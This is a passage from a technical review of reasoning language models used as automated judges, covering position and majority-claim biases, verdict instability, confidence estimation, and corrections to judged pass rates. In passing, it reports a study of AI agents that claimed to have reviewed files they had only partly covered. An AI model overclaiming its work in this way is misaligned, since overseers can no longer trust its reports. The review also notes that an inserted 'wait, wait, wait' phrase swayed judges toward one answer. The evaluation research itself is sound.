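| Model | Majority claim, preferences | Expert claim, facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.5 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, claims that a majority favored one answer reduced each reasoning model's accuracy less than that of the non-reasoning model it was paired with, although they write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims. The reasoning models were still badly affected. On one preference set, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. In the traces, the model often began with an independent assessment, then considered the majority claim and adjusted its criteria until they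 supported the popular answer.

For expert claims, one reasoning model did better than its counterpart and the other did worse. GPT-4o, which produces no reasoning trace, resisted both kinds of claim better than either reasoning model. Other differences between models therefore matter at least as much as whether a model produces a trace.

The researchers also found that reasoning models favoured the answer in the last position. R1's accuracy was on average 11 points higher when the better answer came second. They suggest that a model trained on reasoning traces treats earlier text as preliminary and later text as the conclusion. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers made the DeepSeek models favour the second one more, which supports this explanation. They call this superficial reflection bias. But the gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3, at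 34.5 points, so reasoning training is unlikely to be the bias's main source. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that encourages it.

Small differences in this study mean little, because the distilled model's accuracy on mathematics questions before any manipulation was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another. Each figure is an average over three repetitions at temperature 0.7, so either the samples of questions differed or the model was very unstable.

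Instructions can reduce some of these biases. When R1 was shown a false claim about majority opinion on one preference set, its accuracy was 50%. A general request to reflect on possible bias raised this to 57%, a warning against specific biases raised it to 68%, and five examples of unbiased verdicts raised it to 75%. On chemistry questions, the general request worked best for R1, raising accuracy from 81% to 92%, while the examples had no effect.

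Instructions can also introduce bias, and reasoning does not reliably protect against it. Laddha and colleagues told judges to adopt personas such as a strict or lenient examiner. The strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points when it reasoned, but by about 1 point when it gave a quick verdict. The lenient persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 2 points when it reasoned and by 10 when it gave a quick verdict.

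### When the answer comes with its own trace

If the model under review is a reasoning model, the judge can be given its trace as well as its answer. The trace might expose a mistake, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. This option is mostly limited to open models, because developers of the leading closed models hide the traces.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 questions from each of several datasets. Ten judges decided whether each answer was correct, with and without seeing its reasoning trace. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

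| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-Z1-32B, reasoning | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

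The trace made the weaker judges accept most wrong answers. GLM-Z1-32B, the reasoning model in the GLM family, accepted fewer wrong answers than GLM-4-32B with and without the trace, but the trace tripled its rate of accepting them. The ability to reason evidently does not stop a judge from following the reasoning in a trace.

Seeing the trace mostly made the strong judges stricter, so they rejected many right answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the trace as evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy, for instance, rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, because that share of the answers was wrong. Giving equal weight to accuracy on right and wrong answers removes the advantage of rejecting more. By that measure, Claude fell from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o from 79% to 77%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 73% to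 76%.

On GSM8K, accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction. With the trace, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted 99% of all answers, and 94% of the answers were right. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%.

A trace can mislead a judge because it stays coherent after an early error. In one example, a trace answering a question about who appears in a music video placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned plausibly to the wrong person. The problem is worse when a more capable model writes the trace. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, reading the trace made every judge, including the strong ones, more likely to accept wrong answers.

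To find out which features of a trace persuade a judge, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts that broke its flow. Nearly all judges became more likely to reject the answer. Replacing these facts with false ones increased rejections further. The judges therefore penalised both poor flow and false statements.

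## How stable a reasoning judge's verdicts are and what its confidence means

A judge's verdict is sampled, so a second run on the same input may give a different one. When a judge answers directly, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores can show how close the decision was. After a reasoning trace, nearly all the probability tends to fall on one score, and the remaining uncertainty appears only as differences between runs. Users can measure those differences by repeating the judgment, or try to estimate how reliable a single verdict is from the judge's written analysis or its internal states.

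### How a trace narrows the distribution of scores

The mean of a direct judge's scores can rank two outputs that have the same most likely score. In the earlier example, a judge gave an output a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for a mean of 7.2. If the probabilities for another output are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, its most likely score is also 7, but its mean is 6.8.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most likely score. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. They also compared judges with and without a chain of thought, using the mean for both, and scoring without one did better in 30 of 40 cases. They attribute this to the chain of thought sharpening the distribution, which brings the mean close to the most likely score and leaves little benefit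 from using it. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the chain of thought reduced the spread of its distribution from 0.103 to 0.039.

This is implicit answer conditioning again, with a verdict in place of an answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same problem in a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before choosing one of four verdicts. The judge had already settled on a verdict in the reasoning field, and the verdict token only copied it. Direct answers are not always more informative. When the researchers told the judge to reply with a single letter, the three letters it didn't choose had log-probabilities of −24 to −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion.

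A narrower distribution after a trace does not mean that the judge has become more certain. The variance of its scores has two parts:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | trace)] + Var(E[score | trace])

The spread in a reasoning judge's verdicts has two parts: the spread that remains once a trace is finished and the spread between traces. A judge that answers directly has only the first. Producing a trace shrinks the first part but adds the second, which can't be measured from a single run. Wang, Zhang and Choi took one trace per judgment, picking the most likely token at each step, so they measured only the first part. Their results show that a single trace hides information about close decisions, but not that direct scoring would beat an average over many traces.

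Their judges were also instruction-tuned models prompted to reason. The evidence on models trained to reason is less direct. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and two other models as judges. They described the distribution over verdicts as "sharply peaked" once a reasoning trace is complete, and found that weighting verdicts by their probabilities added little.

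Two studies of other confidence methods also measured how well token probabilities ranked right judgments above wrong ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the answer pairs in JudgeBench to test judges that reason before giving a verdict. The AUROC was 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.51 to 0.64 for three J1 judges, which are Llama and Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning to reason this way. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to say, without a reasoning trace, whether a mathematics solution was correct. The probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87. The judges that reasoned first had lower AUROCs, as expected, but the tasks and models differ so much that the trace may account for little of the gap. A proper test would compare the mean and the top score from one reasoning judge, with its trace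 switched on and off.

### Averaging over traces and what it costs

Because the hidden spread lies between traces, the repair is to sample several traces and average their scores. Suppose 60% of a judge's traces end at 7 and 40% at 5, each time with near certainty. One run then reports either 7 or 5 and gives no sign that the other score was likely. The mean over all traces is 6.2, and the standard deviation of a single score is 0.98. The average of K runs has a standard error of

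0.98 / √K

which is 0.31 for ten runs. Taking the most common of the ten scores would throw the repair away. It would give 7 in 63% of such sets and 5 in 17%, with a tie in the rest.

An average over ten runs is still not very precise. The difference between two answers' averages has a standard error of 0.44 points, so a true gap of half a point would often go undetected. Reducing the standard error of one answer's average to 0.1 points would take 96 runs.

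If each trace has 1,000 tokens, ten runs with Claude Fable 5.2 cost 40 cents per answer, or $400 for a test set of 1,000 answers. A direct judge reads the prompt once and writes one token. If it tended to give the same scores as the reasoning judge, the probabilities at that token would give the mean of 6.2 in a single run.

A direct judge may not have the same preferences as a reasoning judge. Thinking made the small judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested much more accurate on hard chat, mathematics and code. Where a direct judge is often wrong, a precise estimate of its verdict is of little use. Direct scoring looks better suited to matters of taste or policy, where a reasoning trace adds less.

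Dropping the written reasoning also made most judges less consistent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which told them to give their decision without an explanation. On the harder of its two test sets, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better. This does not contradict Wang, Zhang and Choi, because the study compared the scores and verdicts that judges wrote, not the means of their distributions. A judge that answers without reasoning may work well only if its full distribution is used.

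First-token probabilities can mislead when a judge does not begin with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges opened with something else on 12% to 49% of answer pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. A program can still read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first token, but on these pairs they mostly reflect which answer came first. Over 924 such pairs, swapping the answers changed the verdict read from the first token 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict read after the judge had finished writing.

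Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so it hardly revealed the problem. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge begins with a verdict token, which can be measured without labelled data. Even a judge that begins this way may open with one letter and then conclude in favour of the other, which happened on up to 5.5% of pairs.

Users of the leading closed models cannot get token probabilities while the models reason, so they have to pay for repeated runs.

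### How often repeated verdicts change

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with its most common verdict. It doesn't count changes of verdict caused by swapping the order of the answers.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
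| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Pairs above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

About half of the pairs account for most of the average flip rate. On those pairs, the mean flip rate was 23.6%, and at that rate two runs disagree 36% of the time (2 × 0.236 × 0.764). On the other half, the judges almost always gave the same verdict, with a mean flip rate of 2.9%.

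These rates are high partly because of the study's design. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so many comparisons had no clear winner. According to the paper, the order of the two answers also varied randomly between runs, so some flips may come from position. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still had a mean flip rate of 7.9%, all of it from seven pairs that averaged about 33% each. Yagubyan suggests rounding differences on OpenAI's servers as the cause, but verdicts that depend on the order of the answers would more easily produce flip rates of this size.

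Voting over several runs settles the clear cases quickly and the close ones hardly at all. If each run independently departs from the more common verdict with a fixed probability, a majority vote gives the less common verdict this often:

| Flip rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 24% | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 37% |

In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs on average, but for the less stable half of the pairs, 50 runs were not enough. The majority verdict can itself be wrong, although the paper calls mismatches with it "incorrect outcomes".

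Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, 50 times. Each answer's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score of 9 against a single 8 is therefore weak evidence of a difference. Yagubyan argues that judges pick winners where their own scores show no real gap, because one set of answers did not score significantly higher than the other overall. But that test would miss gaps that favour one set on some questions and the other set on others. With 50 scores per answer, the standard error of the gap on a single question is only about 0.12 points, so many of the gaps may well be real.

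Neither of these judges is a reasoning model. The repeat-run figures for judges that reason, or can be set to reason longer, are lower.

| Judge | Task | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 29 close pairs, random order, temperature 1.0 | 13.6% of verdicts against the majority |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 774 incomplete reviews by AI agents, identical input | 2.3% against the majority |
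| gpt-oss-120b | JudgeBench, temperature 0 | 4.1% against the majority |
| Judges in *OSReward* | records of computer use, temperature 0.7 | 6–9% changed on a re-run |

The Claude figure comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The judge decided whether an agent that had reviewed only part of its files admitted this, failed to mention it, or claimed to have covered everything. Over eight runs per item, 705 of the 774 items got the same verdict every time. On the other 69, about a quarter of the verdicts differed from the majority, which is close to the rate on Yagubyan's less stable pairs. Most of these items were split between failing to mention the gap and claiming to have covered everything.

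The gpt-oss-120b figure is from Norman and colleagues. It is well below the 11.5% of verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers.

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges on deciding whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. Overall accuracy barely changed between runs because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is reassuring for a benchmark score but not for training, where each verdict is the reward for one output. A stronger thinking setting raised the weakest judge's accuracy by a few points but barely helped the best judges.

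The table cannot show that reasoning makes verdicts more stable, because the tasks differ too much. For example, checking whether a report admits a gap is easier than choosing between two good essays. There is better evidence that verdicts vary mostly on a small share of borderline items, for both reasoning judges and others. A user could run every item two or three times, then do more runs only on items whose verdicts differ.

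### Combining repeated verdicts

A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split alike. Dadkhahi and colleagues keep the difference by working with the counts. If c₊ runs prefer the first answer, c₋ the second, and c₀ of n runs call a tie, they compute

s = ½ · log[(c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1)]  and  t = log[(c₀ + 1) / (n + 1)]

The first measures how one-sided the votes are and the second how common ties are. A formula with three fitted parameters turns them into probabilities:

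P(first) = eᵘ / Z,  P(second) = e⁻ᵘ / Z,  P(tie) = e^η / Z

where u = βs, η = η₀ + γt, and Z makes the three add up to 1. The final verdict is the one with the smallest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistaken tie.

With β = 1 and the other two parameters at 0, a 5–4 split gives probabilities of 0.36 for the first answer, 0.30 for the second and 0.33 for a tie. The expected error is 0.94 for choosing the first answer and 0.67 for calling a tie, so the method calls a tie. A 9–0 split gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.07 and 0.22, so the method chooses the first answer. The researchers fit the parameters on a small set of labelled comparisons and collect half of the runs with the answers in each order. On machine translation and RewardBench 2, the method had a lower average error than majority voting and other standard ways of combining runs.

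The parameters have to be fitted because judges differ in how readily they call ties, and a judge's tie rate can change with the prompt. On pairs of translations that people had rated equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash called ties 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the time under three slightly different prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rate only ranged from 28.9% to 32.6%. The parameters may therefore need refitting when the prompt changes.

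Forbidding ties also increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias toward the first translation. When it had to pick a winner between equal translations, it chose the first 385 times and the second 287 times, a bias of 14.6%. When ties were allowed, the counts were 220 and 199. Dadkhahi and colleagues report the remaining bias as 3.1%, but their own formula, which leaves out ties, gives 5.0%.

### Confidence from the judge's written analysis

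VERDI, from Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, estimates how reliable a single verdict is. It applies to judges that check claims against a source, for instance a generated summary against the original article. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims, check each one and then give a verdict. A program reads the resulting analysis and computes three signals:

- Step–verdict alignment is the share of steps with a conclusion that support the final verdict.
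- Claim-level margin is the share of claims that point in the majority direction.
- Evidence grounding is the share of the judge's quotations that appear in the source, weighted by length.

A logistic regression uses these and four counts (length, hedging words, negations and quotations) to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. It needs labelled verdicts for fitting but no further calls to the judge. The method also works on closed models because the analysis is part of the visible output.

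Qi and colleagues tested it on news summaries (SummEval) and on claims checked against Wikipedia (FEVER) or biomedical abstracts (SciFact). The table gives AUROCs.

| Judge and signal | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, length of analysis | 0.561 | 0.574 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
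| Qwen3.5-27B, token probability | 0.325 | 0.479 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B, VERDI | 0.637 | 0.560 | – |

More than 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999, but the judge was often wrong, so the probabilities were useless as measures of confidence. They also did poorly at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. On SummEval, wrong verdicts even tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. The same happened with all three Qwen3.5 models that Qi and colleagues tested.

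These token probabilities all come from verdicts given after a written analysis, not a trained reasoning trace. GPT-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model, the researchers switched thinking off in the Qwen models, and GPT-5.4-mini does not provide token probabilities while it reasons. Results after a reasoning trace would probably be similar but may not be identical.

On Indeed's internal checks of generated text about job applicants, token probabilities sometimes ranked GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts better than VERDI did. They were better for verdicts on whether the text contained any attributed claims (AUROC 0.912 against 0.806), but worse for verdicts on whether those claims were accurate (0.716 against 0.825). For detecting exaggerated promises, which involves no claim-by-claim checking, VERDI's AUROC was 0.459, slightly worse than guessing.

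The three structural signals also contribute less than the method's design suggests. On the internal data, the four simple counts alone had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.832 for all seven features. On FEVER, the number of negations was the best single signal, at 0.718. These counts depend on the judge's style and the task, and a regression fitted on the internal data scored only 0.517 on SummEval.

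Alignment can make a sound "no" based on a single false claim look less reliable than a "yes" that every step supports. In an example from the paper, a judge checks three claims about an applicant, finds evidence for two and none for the third, and correctly answers that the text is not accurate. Only one of the three steps supports that verdict, so the alignment is 0.33 by the definition, though the paper gives 0.67.

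The method also cannot catch an analysis that is wrong from start to finish. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. VERDI does not apply to choosing between two answers, which is much of what developers use judges for. It can still save work where it does apply. In one check of job details, where GPT-5.4-mini was right 83.7% of the time, sending 22.9% of the verdicts to a person caught 87.7% of the errors.

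### Probes on a judge's internal states

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether a probe could give calibrated confidence in a reasoning judge's verdict. Their probe is a single linear layer applied to the judge's internal state at the last token, around the middle of the network. They trained it to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes, using a mix of human preferences and questions that have right answers. They also prompted the judges to state any doubts before the verdict.

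The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for three judges trained to reason. Measuring agreement requires ten runs, so it takes about ten times as much computation as the other two confidence measures.

| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Qwen-32B, JudgeBench | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| J1-Llama-70B, JudgeBench | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| gpt-oss-20b, JudgeBench | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
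| J1-Qwen-32B, RewardBench | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.128 |
| J1-Llama-70B, RewardBench | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-20b, RewardBench | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

The probes were not trained on JudgeBench, but they clearly improved the calibration of the two J1 judges on it. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's ECE was no better than that of stated confidence, but the probe did better on the Kuiper statistic, the paper's preferred measure. This statistic measures the largest build-up of over- or underconfidence as confidence rises, and gives more weight to confident verdicts.

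On RewardBench, the judges were right on more than 90% of pairs, so a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated there. The probes' confidence estimates were too low because the probes had been trained on harder material. Radharapu and colleagues see these low estimates as an advantage where overconfidence would be harmful.

Refitting the scale on labelled verdicts could correct this caution but would not improve the ranking of verdicts, where the probes helped little. The probes were much better at estimating how often a judge is right than at identifying which verdicts are wrong. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.691 for J1-Qwen-32B, against 0.689 for stated confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.620, against 0.645. Across all seven judges in that comparison, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

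Gulati and Wunder obtained better rankings with direct judges and an easier task. Each of their models solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions with a "yes" or "no". Their probe combines 32 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91 and exceeded that of the "yes" probability in five of six combinations of model and test.

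They also point out that AUROC averages over every possible amount of checking, while a user usually has time to check only a small share of solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B on the school mathematics set GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the "yes" probability (0.858 against 0.873). But checking the 5% of solutions with the lowest probe scores would catch about 43 of the 107 wrong ones, compared with about 33 using the "yes" probability.

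The probes lost their advantage when the researchers trained them on one mathematics set and tested them on another. The "yes" probability, which needs no training, did better in five of six cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on the harder MATH problems, compared with 0.696 for the "yes" probability and 0.865 for a probe trained on MATH. The researchers also used different numerical precision for the model's weights and different length limits for solutions on the two sets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

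## How to test a reasoning model before using it as a judge

To learn how often a judge will be wrong on a new task, users have to compare its verdicts with known answers on the kind of output they plan to grade. The judge's consistency with itself, or with other judges, is a poor guide to this. Once users have measured the judge's errors separately for each kind of model under review, they can correct its pass rates for those errors.

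### The procedure

A sound test has six parts:

1. Collect outputs from the intended task, including some from every model the judge will grade, and have people label them.
2. If the judge compares pairs of answers, show it each pair in both orders.
3. Run the judge several times on identical input.
4. Fix the reasoning effort, token limit, model version and prompt, and report them.
5. Count the verdicts that hit the token limit or that the program could not read.
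6. Report how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, as two separate rates.

The second and third steps belong together, because a verdict that changes after a single swap of the answers may reflect position bias, random variation between runs, or both. The swap is also necessary for accurate judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on four datasets. MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate judge on one dataset but changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another when the order of the answers was reversed.

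The fourth step matters because a judge can behave like a different judge when its settings change. Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge with short, medium and long traces, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement with their reference judge rose with trace length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

Replacing the judge with a larger or newer model also calls for a new test. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models across four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. After correction for multiple testing, only two showed a significant improvement, both from the 1.7- to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 76.9%, slightly below the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 77.9%.

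### Why a judge's consistency cannot replace labels

Labels from people are expensive, but agreement between judges is not a reliable substitute. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal analyses at high reasoning effort. The models agreed with each other on how thorough the analyses were much more than three trained law students did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance). But each model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

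The students' ratings were a weak standard, because nearly all of them were 4 or 5 out of 5. If the reliability of one student's ratings is 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The labelled examples therefore need to differ clearly in quality, and at least two people should label some of them to measure how far they agree.

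Some statistics from educational testing seem to measure a judge without labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on 210 constructed science answers. Each answer came with a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu knew which of them the answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent.

The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to rank the answers in the same way. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true labels, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as one that got 4.7% of the claims wrong. The value depends heavily on the answers. For c checklist items with an average correlation r between them, it is roughly

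KR-20 ≈ c · r / [1 + (c − 1) · r]

With ten items and the measured correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.52. In simulations with the same rate of judge errors, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, look like the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Across four pass marks, an error-free judge scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the first and 0.75 to 0.85 on the second. The real judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the true labels, to show what a perfect judge would score.

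Measured against the labels, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than changing the judge.

### Missing verdicts

In the same study, 30 of the 210 answers had no complete set of readable verdicts. All 30 came from three questions, and they included every answer to two of those questions. The measured error rates therefore cover only the answers that the judge could fully grade. A reasoning judge with a token limit carries a similar risk, since the hardest outputs to judge tend to need the longest traces.

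Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs, passes 600, fails 350 and returns no readable verdict for 50. The pass rate is 63% if the user drops those 50 outputs, 60% if those outputs count as failures and 65% if they count as passes. Reporting the number of missing verdicts lets readers work out this range.

An unlogged default verdict can do more damage. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Their program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log these substitutions, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from replacing default votes with real ones.

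### Correcting the pass rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The pass rate it reports combines right answers that it accepts with wrong ones that it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate · sensitivity + (1 − true rate) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

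true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, an observed pass rate of 65% implies a true rate of (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. This judge overstates true rates below 80% and understates those above it. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and no correction can recover the true rate.

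A single accuracy figure is not enough, because two judges with the same accuracy can give very different results. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55 is right 75% of the time on a balanced test, and so is a judge with those two values swapped. But if 60% of the items are truly positive, the first judge labels 75% of all items positive and the second labels 35% positive.

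### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Without its small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate θ is

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² · s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

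Here p is the observed pass rate on n outputs, s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers, and s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers. The table applies the formula to the example judge, with equal numbers of right and wrong labelled answers.

| Method | Outputs judged | Human labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 1,000 | 0 | 65% ± 3.0 |
| Corrected rate | 1,000 | 200 | 60% ± 6.7 |
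| Corrected rate | unlimited | 200 | 60% ± 5.4 |
| Corrected rate | 1,000 | 800 | 60% ± 4.8 |
| People grade a random sample, no judge | 0 | 200 | 60% ± 6.8 |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. After the user corrects the rate, judging more outputs narrows the interval only up to a point, because the error rates are still uncertain.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can bring the full width of the interval below 10 percentage points when specificity is 0.7, sensitivity is 0.9 and the observed pass rate is 30%. This case needs unusually few labels because the corrected pass rate is zero, which removes the lower half of the interval. At an observed rate of 50%, the formula requires nearly 900 labels.

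Choosing which answers to label can reduce the number. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then dividing the rest in the ratio

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁)]

At a pass rate of 30% with those error rates, this means labelling about four wrong answers for every right one.

In the last row of the table, the corrected rate from 1,000 judged outputs is hardly more precise than the rate from people grading 200 outputs directly, so a judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, a judge below about 85% on both can't beat direct grading with the same number of labels, however many outputs it judges. At 90% on both, it does better if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the conditions for beating direct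 grading, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge can still be useful for grading individual outputs.

### Separate error rates for each kind of candidate

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers it grades. Suppose the judge in the example moves on to a second model, whose wrong answers are more persuasive, and its specificity falls to 0.40. The second model also has a true rate of 60%, but the observed rate is

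0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81

The raw figures show a 16-point lead for the second model, although the two models are equally good. Correcting both figures with the original error rates widens the gap to 21 points, at 60% and 81%. Specificity could fall like this if the judge can see the second model's reasoning traces, since reading a trace made the weaker judges in earlier tests accept more wrong answers.

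*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the problem in real data. Two judges assessed the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the biology results for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | – |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | – |
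| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Applying the judge's error rates for Qwen to Gemma as well turned Gemma's small lead into a large deficit, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence but widened the interval to between −63.5 and +52.8. The interval is so wide because the judge's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma add up to only 1.09, and the correction divides by that sum minus 1, which is 0.09.

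The judges had to decide whether each model's working was sound without seeing the final answer, but the true label depended only on that answer. Some of the rejections counted as wrong may therefore have been fair criticism of faulty working. Even so, the pass rate is a misleading estimate of accuracy.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the labels:

estimate = accuracy on labelled outputs + λ · (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

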